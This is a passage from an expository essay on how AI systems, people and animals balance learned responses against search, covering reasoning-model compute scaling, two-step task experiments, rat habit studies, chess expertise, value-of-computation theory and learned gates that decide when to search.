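| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

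TerminalBench scores seem not to respond to longer runs only because the benchmark's usual budget was already close to the experiment's limit. HealthBench scores do not respond to longer runs, though, at least with this set-up, so no realistic amount of thinking would replace better training there. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

McFadyen and colleagues also tested how much a checker helps. They let models submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs told them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it, though the 9.3 is inflated because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. The feedback made no clear difference on FrontierMath or TerminalBench.

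Splitting the tokens among ten separate attempts, and counting a question as solved if any attempt was correct, raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. Newer models gained less from separate attempts, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

These experiments also cast doubt on the idea that training simply replaces search. In Hex, a better-trained program needs less search for the same result. McFadyen and colleagues found that this partly holds for language models. On four of six benchmarks, newer models used fewer tokens on problems they could solve. But most of the progress between generations came from solving harder problems and solving them more reliably, often at large budgets where older models had stopped improving. Ruiloba Portilla describes a similar pattern in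 two open models from OpenAI, one with nine times the training compute of the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on a test of customer-service conversations.

More training reduces the amount of search a model needs on problems it can already solve. It can also make search useful on problems just out of the model's reach, where search didn't help before, and the best response there may be to increase both training and search.

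### Measuring the rate directly

An experiment like Jones's would be a good way to settle the dispute over language models. Researchers would train a series of models by the same method with different amounts of compute, varying the initial training and the reinforcement learning separately. They would test every model over the same wide range of inference budgets, then draw lines connecting the combinations of training and inference compute that reach equal scores. The slope of each line is the exchange rate between the two. Researchers can't isolate this rate by comparing models from different companies and years, because those models differ in method as well as compute.

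The measurements would have to be in operations rather than tokens, and include failed attempts and the work of any verifier. They should also separate easy problems from hard ones and include a condition in which the model gets no feedback on whether it is right. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets over a large shared range. This comparison would supply the inference half of the data.

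Two runs of the same model at different budgets can also differ in accuracy by chance alone. *LLM Complexity* (2026) avoids this by having a model write one long piece of reasoning, up to 16,000 tokens, then cutting it off at several earlier points and asking for an answer at each. Any change in accuracy then comes from the added reasoning. The method may understate accuracy at short budgets, though, because a model that knew it had only 1,000 tokens might have used them differently.

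The shape of the lines would matter as much as their slope. If they stayed straight down to a single pass, enough training could remove the need for search at any level of performance the experiment covered. If they turned upwards before that point, each increase in training would save less inference, and some search would remain worthwhile at any training budget. Ruiloba Portilla's rough plots bend upwards in this way, but they mix many kinds of model. Only a company that trains frontier models could run the full experiment at their scale.

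## What people and animals do

Animals also have limited time and energy for computation, and evolution shaped how they use it. If every compute-bounded agent must balance learned responses and search, animals should do so too, relying on stored responses in situations that recur and searching in unfamiliar ones when there is time. A brain could have ended up with both methods by accident, so a balance that shifts with practice, time pressure and the benefit of deciding well would be stronger evidence than the presence of both.

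Neuroscientists usually describe the division as one between habits and planning. In reinforcement learning terms, habits are model-free and rely on stored values, while planning is model-based.

### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed an experiment that many later studies adapt (*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011). Each of their 17 participants made about 200 pairs of choices. The first was between two symbols, here called A and B. A led to a red screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and B had the opposite odds (the colours are only labels). Each screen offered two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drifted slowly, so participants had to keep learning.

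Suppose someone chooses A, which rarely leads to the blue screen, but reaches that screen and wins money. A habit learner repeats whatever came before a reward, so it becomes more likely to choose A again. A planner becomes more likely to choose B, because B usually leads to the blue screen. After a common transition, the two strategies agree. A habit learner therefore tends to repeat rewarded first choices after either kind of transition, while a planner tends to repeat them after common transitions and switch after rare ones.

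The group as a whole showed both signatures. Daw and colleagues then modelled the value that each participant gave to a first choice as a weighted average,

$$Q = w\,Q_{\text{plan}} + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{habit}},$$

and found a median $w$ of 0.39. They also scanned participants' brains. Neuroscientists had linked one signal in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, to habit learning alone. But the signal reflected planning too, and did so more strongly in people whose choices showed more planning. Daw and colleagues concluded that the brain may not have a separate habit learner at all.

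The task is poorly suited to studying efficient use of computation, because planning barely increases the chance of winning. Suppose the best symbol on the blue screen wins 60% of the time and the best on the red screen wins 50%. Choosing B then wins $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 57\%$ of the time, and choosing A wins 53%. Someone who always makes the better first choice wins only two percentage points more often than someone who chooses at random, or about four extra wins in 200 trials. Kool and colleagues also found in simulations that planning did not improve performance in the original task (*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, 2016).

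So the people who planned in this task gained almost nothing by it. They may have planned out of habit from everyday life, where planning often helps. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn to adjust their strategy to the environment, and concluded that the environment's demands guide how much people plan.

### Habits that may be mistaken plans

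Some of what looks like habit in this task may be planning by people who have misunderstood it. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, replaced the usual abstract instructions with a story that gave a reason for the rare transitions. In one version, participants took the role of musicians who travelled by magic carpet to play for genies on two mountains. With these instructions, people's choices showed little or no sign of habit. The researchers hadn't predicted this. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, a short account of the project, explains that they had set out to study habits and wrote the story only because their first results fit neither habit nor planning.

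Their 2018 poster of the same name gives preliminary figures. The median weight on planning was 0.76 in one story version and 0.79 in the other, compared with 0.39 in the original experiment and 0.27 among 206 people in Kool and colleagues' study. The poster also describes simulated agents that always plan, but from a false belief. One kind believes that a particular first symbol is unlucky and halves the value of whatever follows it. The standard analysis wrongly classed these agents as part habit and part planning. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) showed in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* that the opposite mistake is also possible, because agents that cannot plan produce the planning signature under some changes to the task.

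In a later replication, 59 people received the story instructions, more than in either original group, and their choices again showed a mixture of habit and planning. Excluding participants who had failed questions about the task did not meaningfully change the result. In a second group, the symbols kept fixed positions on the screen, so people could link each one to a hand movement. These participants repeated rewarded choices somewhat more, but their estimated weight on planning was almost the same.

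The objection therefore casts more doubt on the two-step task as a measure of planning than on the existence of habits. An estimate of 39% planning could mean that people plan 39% of the time, or that most of them plan nearly all the time but misunderstand the rules.

### Competition between habit and planning in rats

Rats provide clearer evidence of habit, in an experiment that doesn't require them to understand instructions. A hungry rat learns to press a lever and then enter a food compartment to get a pellet. The experimenter then makes the pellets unattractive, either by feeding the rat on them beforehand or by pairing them with illness. In the test, the lever no longer delivers food, and the experimenter measures whether the rat still presses it. A rat that plans should press less, because it connects the lever with a food it no longer wants, while a rat acting from habit should keep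 pressing, because the value it stored for pressing hasn't changed.

When a food loses its value, rats with moderate training press the lever for it less, but rats with extensive training press about as much as before. So practice moves control from planning to stored values, as the universal claim predicts for a recurring situation. However, if rats have two actions that earn different foods, they keep responding to the change in value even after extensive training.

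*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explains this pattern by proposing that the brain runs both methods and uses whichever is less uncertain. Planning makes better use of limited experience, because one new fact about the task immediately changes the value of every action that depends on it. Stored values need more experience to become accurate, but recalling them adds no error, whereas each step of planning adds a little because the brain can't fully search a large tree of possibilities.

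Suppose, using invented numbers, that early in training the planner's uncertainty is 0.020 plus 0.004 for each step it looks ahead, while the stored value's is 0.040. The planner's uncertainty is lower for both actions, so it controls both. After long training, the planner's uncertainty has fallen to 0.004 plus 0.004 per step, and the stored value's to 0.010. Pressing the lever is two steps from the food, so the planner's uncertainty is 0.012 and habit takes over. Entering the food compartment is one step away, so the planner's uncertainty is 0.008 and planning keeps control. When experience is spread over two actions and two foods, the stored values stay uncertain for longer, so planning can keep control of the lever too.

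Simulations of this rule reproduced all these patterns in outline, but this is limited support for the theory because Daw, Niv and Dayan built it to account for results they already knew. The evidence that rats keep planning the final step after long training was also weak. The effects of brain damage are stronger evidence that the two methods are separate, and they indicate that each can take over when the other fails. Rats that have lost the dopamine supply to one part of the striatum still plan after extensive training, while rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex act from habit even after moderate training.

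Daw, Niv and Dayan argue that the brain has two methods because working out the best action in full takes too much computation, so it needs approximations. This is close to the reasoning behind the universal claim. However, their rule for choosing between the methods compares only accuracy. It treats limited computation as a source of error in the planner's estimates and ignores the time and energy that planning uses. Their habit system also learns from rewards rather than by copying a search, as AlphaGo Zero's network did.

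### Plans that end in stored values

A brain does not have to choose between the two methods. It can plan a few steps and then use a stored value for everything beyond them, much as AlphaGo Zero applies its network's estimate at the edge of its search tree. If an agent looks $k$ steps ahead, it values an action as

$$Q_k(s,a) = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{k-1} + \gamma^k\, Q_{\text{habit}}(s',a').$$

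Here $r_0, r_1, \dots$ are the rewards the agent foresees, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. The last term is the stored value of the best action $a'$ in the situation $s'$ where the plan stops. With $k=0$ the agent acts only from habit, and with a large enough $k$ it plans to the end of the task.

The two-step task is too short to show a partial plan. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, therefore added a third stage. Participants made two choices, each with a 70% chance of its usual result, and ended in one of four final states, only one of which held a reward. The three depths of planning predict different first choices after a rewarded trial:

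| Transitions on the rewarded trial | Full plan | One step, then stored value | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, then common | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common, then rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, then common | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare, then rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

Fifteen people had two seconds for each response, and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds. The model that best fit both groups' first-stage choices mixed full plans with one-step plans and included no pure habit. The hurried group relied significantly more on one-step plans. People who used more one-step plans at the first stage also tended to rely more on habit at the second, where only one step remained.

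This is some of the best evidence that people adjust the balance for the reason the universal claim gives, because the experimenters changed the available time and planning became shallower. But it comes from only 30 students, and the task is more complicated than the one that Feher da Silva and Hare think many people misunderstand. A hurried participant who misunderstood the rules might also appear to plan only one step ahead.

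### Reusing earlier answers

A person who responds flexibly to a changed situation may be recalling an answer they worked out earlier, while learning the task or resting, rather than planning at the time. In one brain-imaging experiment, 20 people did a two-step task whose screens showed faces, tools, body parts or scenes, which produce distinguishable brain activity. Planned choices were accompanied by activity related to the screens still to come, so at least some planning seems to happen at the moment of choice.

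Other experiments suggest that people do store the results of their reasoning. Suppose someone has estimated how likely rain is under a dark sky, and is then asked how likely a match is to be cancelled. The second answer contains the first:

$$P(\text{cancelled}) = P(\text{cancelled}\,|\,\text{rain})\,P(\text{rain}) + P(\text{cancelled}\,|\,\text{dry})\,P(\text{dry}).$$

Reusing an earlier answer saves work but carries over its errors. If matches are cancelled 90% of the time when it rains and 10% of the time otherwise, a 60% chance of rain means a 58% chance of cancellation. Someone who had already put the chance of rain at 80%, and reused that estimate, would say 74%. The answers of an agent that reasoned afresh each time would not depend on earlier questions.

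In *Amortized Hypothesis Generation* (2017), Dasgupta, Gershman and colleagues tested whether people reuse earlier reasoning when they answer a related question. They asked participants two related questions about natural scenes, with some participants under extra mental load. Answers to the second question varied systematically with the structure of the first. The results suggested that people store a summary of their earlier reasoning instead of the individual possibilities they had considered. This amortization happens within minutes, and it resembles learning during use more than a policy fixed by long training.

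*A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (2023) describes something similar in concept learning. People built complicated concepts from simpler ones they had already formed, and they drew different conclusions from the same evidence when its order changed. A model that stored and reused its partial results explained this much better than models without such a store. Storage here extends search rather than replacing it, because the stored pieces let a learner with limited computation reach ideas that would otherwise be too complex to find.

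The evidence that rest produces stored answers is weaker. In *Memory reactivation during rest forms shortcuts in a cognitive map* (2025), researchers triggered some of the participants' memories while they rested. Afterwards, participants were more accurate at linking the sounds involved to outcomes they had to infer. But they weren't significantly faster, although one might expect them to be if they were recalling a finished answer.

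### Whether expertise replaces search

The rats' shift from planning to habit suggests that experts should search less than beginners. Chess research long seemed to support this. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud and found that the best didn't look much further ahead than strong amateurs, though they chose better moves. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon found that after seeing a position from a real game for a few seconds, a master could reconstruct it far better than a beginner, but had little or no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Masters apparently recognise thousands of patterns.

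Bruce Burns reported in 2004 that results in blitz chess, where each player has five minutes for the whole game, accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ordinary ratings. This is a correlation of up to 0.9, so the players who are best with little time to search are mostly also the best with plenty.

The correlation of 0.9 shows that players rank in much the same order in fast games, but they could all still be playing much worse. Five minutes for 40 moves also leaves 7.5 seconds a move, which is enough to look ahead somewhat, and players who search well may also search fast. In 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared grandmasters' games at different speeds and found more and larger errors in the faster games. Jerad Moxley and colleagues found in 2012 that both experts and weaker tournament players improved on their first idea by deliberating.

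Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) measured planning depth more directly. Their game, in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4 × 9 board, was simple enough that they could fit a model to each player's moves. The model searches ahead, scores positions by the patterns in them, and drops unpromising branches. Better players planned deeper, both in the laboratory and in a very large set of games from a mobile app. They also remembered and reconstructed positions more accurately. The researchers inferred planning depth from the model rather than observing it directly, but the model also predicted players' response times and eye movements.

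In games, experts have better intuition and also search deeper, probably because good intuition guides the search, as Anthony and colleagues argued. The overtrained rats faced the same simple situation again and again, whereas most positions in a board game are new after the opening. Chess players play openings, which do recur, largely from memory. Practice seems to replace search where situations repeat exactly and to improve it where they don't, as one would expect from the universal claim.

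### One process under two instructions

Asking people to decide intuitively or deliberately doesn't always lead them to use different methods. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, gave 128 people 60 choices between two stocks. For each stock, four experts predicted good or bad performance, and participants could see how often each expert had been right before. The researchers told one group to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other to reflect and take their time.

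The group instructed to deliberate took 9.2 seconds per choice on average, against 5.6 for the group instructed to decide intuitively, and made the statistically best choice 91% of the time, against 87%. But one kind of model, parallel constraint satisfaction, best described 59% of participants, and this share didn't differ reliably between the groups. In this model, the stocks and experts are points in a network that strengthen or weaken one another until the network settles on one option. An expert's weight depends on $(v-0.5)^P$, where $v$ is the expert's past accuracy and $P$ sets how strongly the person favours the better experts. With $P=1.9$, an expert who was right 80% of the time gets about 30 times the weight of one who was right 55% of the time.

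The model predicts that people decide faster when the experts agree, because the network then settles sooner. Participants did decide faster in those cases. The amount of information was always the same, so adding up the evidence one item at a time should have taken equally long in every case. The model accounted for response times and confidence better in the deliberate group than in the intuitive one, contrary to the idea that deliberation switches people to a different, step-by-step method.

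This result has limited bearing on the balance between intuition and search, because all the evidence was on the screen and no choice led to a further one, so there was nothing to look ahead to. Forst and Glöckner say that other tasks may involve different processes. The experiment is good evidence that people can think longer without searching, and it fits the view that the amount of computation per case can vary within a single process. Other recent work also makes intuition and deliberation harder to separate. In three experiments with 2,572 adults, model-based learning shaped automatic evaluations as well as deliberate ones.

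### When planning pays for prey

In 2020, Ugurcan Mugan and Malcolm MacIver investigated why planning evolved, which laboratory tasks can't show. They simulated a prey animal that has to reach safety while a predator hunts it, and varied how far the prey could see, how many obstacles the landscape contained, and how far ahead the prey planned.

Planning helped little when prey could see only as far as animals do under water, because they usually saw the predator too late for a plan to matter. On land, where animals can see much further, planning helped most in patchy terrain like savanna, where a prey animal could see the predator from a distance and choose a route that kept it out of sight. It helped less in the open, where there was nowhere to hide, and in dense cover, where the animals rarely saw each other.

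Mugan and MacIver proposed that an animal could switch between habit and planning depending on how well connected its surroundings are, and plan mainly where it moves between enclosed and open areas. They link this to the behaviour of rats, which sometimes pause at an important junction and look back and forth between the paths.

In these simulations, the universal claim holds only if the animal can observe enough of its situation for a plan to change the result, even when it has time to plan and the problem is unfamiliar. A fish in murky water may have far less use for search than a mammal on the savanna, even though it is just as compute-bounded. The simulations show where planning would have been an advantage, but they can't show that this advantage is why planning evolved.

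### How independent the evidence is

If brains and AI systems had separately arrived at the same division between intuition and search, that would be good evidence that limited computation pushes agents towards it. Biologists make a similar argument about eyes, which evolved many times because light is useful to many animals. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of separate origins, which is smaller here than the number of studies.

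Most of the evidence comes from humans and rats, whose last common ancestor lived less than 100 million years ago and already had a cortex and a striatum. Finding habits and planning in both species is therefore closer to one observation than two independent ones. The explanations also overlap, since Peter Dayan co-authored the 2005 theory, the two-step experiment and the three-step experiment, all of which describe behaviour in terms of reinforcement learning.

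AI research is also connected to the study of people and animals, and the fields have exchanged ideas for decades. The usual model of habit is temporal-difference learning, an AI method. Its inventors drew on studies of animal conditioning, and neuroscientists later used it to explain dopamine signals. Anthony and colleagues described their Hex program in terms of human intuition and deliberation, while Moskovitz and colleagues used a reinforcement-learning agent to explain habit and control in people. Reasoning models are even more closely connected to people, since they learned from human writing.

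Shared origins explain why researchers looked for this division and why engineers tried it first, but not why it works so well. Engineers borrowed many ideas from psychology that they later dropped, but they kept combining learned evaluation with search because the resulting programs won games. The experiments could also have contradicted the theory, for instance if time pressure had not affected planning depth. The biological evidence therefore gives the universal claim some support, mainly through the effects of practice and time pressure, but it is far from establishing independent convergence.

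### A clean test

Studying animals from a distant lineage could provide independent evidence. The last common ancestor of mammals, octopuses and jumping spiders lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple brain. Some jumping spiders take long detours to reach prey. Researchers could train octopuses or jumping spiders for short and long periods, in tasks with one situation or many, and then make the reward unattractive. If the universal claim is right, the animals will act from habit after long training in a task with one situation, but keep planning in a task with many if they have time.

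Another way is to evolve artificial agents from random starting points. They would have no human data, no built-in search and no separate networks for habit and planning, and each step of computation would have to use up something they need to survive. The Sokoban networks, which developed plans without a built-in planning procedure, are only a partial precedent because engineers chose their design. To test whether an evolved agent searches, researchers could check whether extra time improves its decisions and whether it responds to a changed goal without new training.

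Either test should include environments where the claim predicts no division. Agents that meet only a few situations, thousands of times each, should evolve to store their answers and never search. Agents that face one new problem in a lifetime, with plenty of time to solve it, should evolve to search without first learning a policy for that kind of problem. If the same two-part design appeared in all these environments, it would have a cause other than the one claimed.

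## Deciding when to search and what to store

An agent that can both recall an answer and search for one has to choose between them, and choosing also takes computation. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that rats use whichever method is less uncertain, but their theory leaves out the time planning takes. Robot designers have to account for that time, because a rover that plans too long as a sandstorm approaches may be damaged before it acts.

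### What a unit of thought is worth

In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a measure called the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines it as the expected improvement in a decision from performing a computation and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of all the computation involved. Let $b$ be the agent's current beliefs and $\mu_a(b)$ the value it expects from action $a$. Suppose it performs computation $c$, keeps thinking for as long as that pays, and stops with beliefs $b'$ after $n$ units of thought at a price of $k$ each. Then

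$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \mu_a(b') - kn\big] - \max_a \mu_a(b).$$

The agent should keep thinking while some computation has positive value, and otherwise take the action that looks best. Thinking that can't change the action uses compute without any benefit.

Suppose a game program has to choose between two moves. Move A wins half the time. The program treats every win rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for move B. It can simulate games that start with B, but each simulation carries a penalty of 0.01, or one percentage point of winning chance. After $w$ wins in $n$ simulations, it should estimate B's chance of winning as $(w+1)/(n+2)$.

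At the start both moves look equal, at 0.5. One simulation will move the estimate for B to 0.667 or 0.333, with equal probability. After a win the program would play B and expect 0.667, and after a loss it would play A and expect 0.5. The average is 0.583, so the simulation is worth 0.083 and costs 0.01. If the results keep splitting evenly, each further simulation is worth less:

| Simulations so far, half of them won | Expected gain from one more | Gain minus price |
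|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.009 |
| 20 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 22 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.006 | −0.004 |

After 22 simulations the program should stop and play either move. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), the source of the model in this example, proves that the best method here never runs more than $0.25/k - 3$ simulations, whatever the results. That limit is 22 when $k$ is 0.01, as it is here, and 247 when $k$ is 0.001. Knowing B's exact winning rate would be worth 0.125, so the program should average no more than $0.125/k$ simulations, which is 12.5 in this example.

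The table covers only one more simulation at a time, which is the usual shortcut and tends to end the search too early. Suppose the program has run one simulation of B and won it, so B stands at 0.667. A loss in the next would lower B only to 0.5, level with A. No single simulation can make A the better choice, so a program using the shortcut would stop. But two losses in a row would lower B to 0.4, below A. Simulating once more, and a second time only after a loss, improves the expected result by 0.017 and carries an average simulation penalty of 0.013, so it is slightly better than stopping.

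### Thinking about whether to think

Calculating the full value of computation means considering every way the agent's later thinking might go, which *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes as intractable in general. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves that three simplified problems about how to allocate limited deliberation are computationally hard, and one of them is NP-hard even under a natural restriction.

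*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) examines agents that must decide at every step whether to plan or act. Making that decision optimally is at most polynomially harder than planning, but it still takes more computation than planning alone, and setting up the decision may require solving the whole planning problem first. The agent then has to divide its time between planning and deciding whether to plan, which is another decision of the same kind.

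Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, illustrates this regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. If they deliberate first, they must choose how to deliberate, and if they deliberate about that choice, they must choose how to do that, and so on. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, shows that if the sequence continues past every finite level, it generates a consistent model of all the agent's options as the agent perceives them. In that model, the agent picks the option that seems best. Economists can therefore assume without contradiction that a limited agent uses the best procedure. But Thorstad points out that the effort needed to solve each level grows rapidly and that further levels soon add little, so a problem with infinitely many levels hardly resembles the one a limited agent faces.

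Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality avoids the regress by leaving the choice to the designer, who picks the best program for the machine. The program then runs without first computing whether it should. In practice, designers often do this by training a gate, a small network that sets the amount of search from a few facts about the situation. Training takes many trials, but each later decision about whether to search takes one pass that uses little compute. This is amortization applied to the decision to search. It also makes the agent's top-level controller a learned policy, even if nearly all the agent's computation goes into search.

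A well-trained gate will still let some bad answers through. Thorstad discusses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Thorstad argues that these people may have reasoned badly about the price but chosen sensibly how much to reason. Catching every bad quick answer would require checking every quick answer, which takes too much effort. So a few mistakes on questions that needed more thought don't show that a gate is poor. To judge a gate, one has to compare its total results with those of other ways of using the same computation.

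### Gates that control a search

Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, made that comparison in games where time keeps running while the player thinks. They trained AlphaZero-style planners, froze them, and trained a gate on top of each. In Pac-Man, Snake and a real-time version of Tetris, the gate chooses to search for one to four frames, at 32 simulations per frame. During a longer search, the planner's network picks moves without lookahead, in about two milliseconds each. In Speed Hex and Speed Go, the board stays still while the player's clock runs down.

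| Game | Best fixed amount of search | Learned gate |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, score | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris, score | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake, score | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex, expected result (win = 1) | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go, expected result (win = 1) | 0.51 | 0.59 |

In the first three games every option averages 32 simulations per frame, so the gate's advantage comes from when it searches deeply, not from searching more. In Tetris it chose the shortest search almost only on nearly empty boards, where any reasonable placement will do, and longer searches on crowded ones. In Pac-Man it searched longest when the nearest ghost was far away and shortest when a ghost was close. Danger makes a good move more valuable but also makes delay more harmful, so a gate that simply searched longer as danger rose would choose the wrong search lengths in Pac-Man.

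Muppidi and colleagues' gate always searches a little, because even its shortest option runs some simulations. Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, trained a gate that can skip search entirely. It chooses between a reactive policy and A*, a classical algorithm that finds short routes by extending the most promising partial routes first. The policy consists of four networks trained to copy the planner on half of the tasks, so the other half are unfamiliar. A reactive step takes one unit of time. Plans can be short, medium or long, and each step of a plan takes half a unit to work out and one to carry out.

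A gate trained on the same situations as the policy might fail in the same unfamiliar ones, where search is most useful. Labiosa and Hanna therefore give the gate a measure of how uncertain the four networks are, the distance to the goal, its own previous choice, and a short history of all three, instead of letting it see the environment directly. This worked well in the hardest tasks. In a box-pushing puzzle, where a wrong push can make success impossible, the gated agent used 24.3 units of time on average, compared with 44.7 for always making medium plans and 133.0 for never planning. Without the uncertainty measure, its average rose to 73.9. In a robot-arm task, the gated agent used 12.2 units, compared with 30.0 for the best fixed choice. In a simpler task, finding a key and opening a door, the advantage was smaller, at 25.1 units compared with 27.2.

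When Labiosa and Hanna increased the penalty for planning, the gate planned less often, as the value of computation implies it should. But the proportions of short, medium and long plans stayed about the same, even though the penalty for long plans had risen in absolute terms. They infer that the gate had learned when to plan but not how long to plan for. Adding a little randomness to the results of actions, by contrast, increased reactive choices from about 45% to 70%. These mostly replaced long plans, which are more likely to go wrong before the agent can replan.

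### One budget for a whole task

A designer can also measure once how much search a task needs, instead of deciding case by case. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Much Planning Is Enough?* for simulated control tasks, mostly with robots. Their planners improve a set of candidate action sequences over many rounds, using a world model, which is a network trained to predict what each sequence will lead to. With a typical full budget, a planner scores 9,000 sequences for each plan.

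Li and colleagues compared smaller planning budgets with the full budget on the same starting positions and goals. They accepted a budget once they were 95% confident that it lowered the success rate by no more than two percentage points, and then tested it on new episodes. Across 16 combinations of model and task, the accepted budgets averaged 30.0% of the full budget. In 14 of the 16, success on the new episodes was at most two points below that of full planning. In the other two, success was three and six points lower.

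The individual figures behind this average range from 3.3% to 80.0%, so no single budget would have suited all the combinations. The planner INTACT, which starts from actions suggested by a trained network, needed only 3.3% on three of its four tasks. That is a single round of refinement and the smallest budget in the main test range, so INTACT might have needed even less. On those three tasks, good learned suggestions seem to have replaced nearly all of the search.

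In eight of the 16 combinations, the smaller budget did better than the full one. Most of these differences are small enough to be chance, since each figure comes from 100 episodes. But when reaching a target with a simulated arm, INTACT succeeded 100% of the time with 3.3% of its budget and 85% with all of it. A likely reason is that a world model makes errors, and a longer search is more likely to find a plan that looks good only because of an error. In that case, further search would have had a negative value even if it used no compute.

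Calibration takes computation. In one combination, calibration cut the time per episode from 34.3 seconds to 10.9. At those speeds, testing one budget against the full one on 100 episodes would take about 75 minutes, and the agent would need roughly 194 more episodes to save that much time. A robot that does the same job all day would run that many episodes quickly, but one that rarely repeats a job would do better with a gate that already works across many tasks.

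### Effort settings in reasoning models

Effort settings, such as "Ultra" and "Max" for GPT-6.2 Astra, let users influence how long a reasoning model thinks, but the model can still adjust the length of its reasoning to the problem.

In the published figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 produces an average of 9.2 more correct answers per 100 questions and uses as many extra tokens as answering another 150 questions at the lower setting. Each additional correct answer therefore takes about as many tokens as 16 questions at the lower setting. That may be worthwhile for a medical diagnosis but not for a trivia quiz, and a model can account for how much an answer matters to the user only if the user indicates it.

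The average also hides which questions benefited. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, examined this for a simpler kind of effort, sampling several answers and taking the most common. They collected 48 answers to each of 200 competition mathematics questions, and worked out how often 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 samples would give the right result. The best number of samples $m$ for question $x$ is the one that maximises

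$$\mathrm{Acc}(x,m) - \lambda m,$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is accuracy and $\lambda$ is the price of a sample. As the price rises, the best number of samples can only stay the same or fall.

The best allocation gave one sample to each easy question, which the model already answered correctly, and one to each of the hardest, where more samples didn't help. It gave the large budgets to questions of medium difficulty. A uniform budget wastes computation on the easiest and hardest questions, and difficulty alone is a poor guide to how long to think. McFadyen and colleagues found similar evidence in much longer runs, where extra tokens barely raised scores on medical conversations.

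Zhai and colleagues then trained a small classifier to predict the best number of samples from 16 easily computed features of each question, such as its length. Running it adds less than 1% overhead. With an average limit of three samples, it raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy to 57.5%, compared with 51.7% for a fixed budget. The fixed budget was a weak baseline, though, because it had to use two samples, and a vote between two answers can't improve on one. Assigning budgets at random with about the same average gave 53.4%, so choosing which questions got more samples added about four points. In a separate comparison, a linear classifier gave nearly every question a single sample and scored about five points lower than the one they chose.

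These results compare separate attempts and don't measure how much of a single long chain of reasoning is wasted. Cutting one chain short at several points, as in *LLM Complexity*, would test this more directly. If the answers to easy questions usually stopped changing long before the end, that would show that the model stops too late.

### When to change the weights

An agent deciding whether to update its weights has to predict how often it will reuse what it learns. *Agentic-TTT* (Lu and Kankanhalli, 2026) trains a language model to make this choice as questions arrive one after another. The model can answer directly, load a skill it stored earlier, set a question aside until it has enough similar ones to learn from, or train a new skill by one of five methods. Each skill is a small set of additional weights, and the original weights stay frozen, so the model can ignore a bad update later.

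They first trained this controller on worked examples, and kept an example of updating only if its gain over expected future use justified the computation. If an update adds $g$ to the chance of a right answer each time, the agent expects to use it $m$ times, and training it takes $c$ times the computation of a direct answer, the rule amounts to

$$m g > \lambda \log_{10}(1+c).$$

Suppose $c = 1{,}000$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, so the penalty is 0.3. An update that adds 0.1 per question is worth training if the agent expects to use it more than three times. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the controller using the gains from its decisions.

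The logarithmic penalty understates the burden of very compute-intensive updates. An update that took ten times as much computation would have a penalty of only 0.4 and would need to be useful on just over four questions instead of just over three. If the penalty were proportional to computation, the required number of uses would rise about tenfold.

Lu and Kankanhalli tested the controller with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, on 176 questions in eight areas. With no penalty for computation, accuracy rose from 25.6% to 51.0%. Over three runs, updating or loading a skill corrected 141 wrong answers and made 7 right ones wrong. The model used stored skills for 100 answers, which improved 61 of them and made one worse. The gains are larger than an ordinary stream of questions would give, because Lu and Kankanhalli chose mostly questions on which some update helped.

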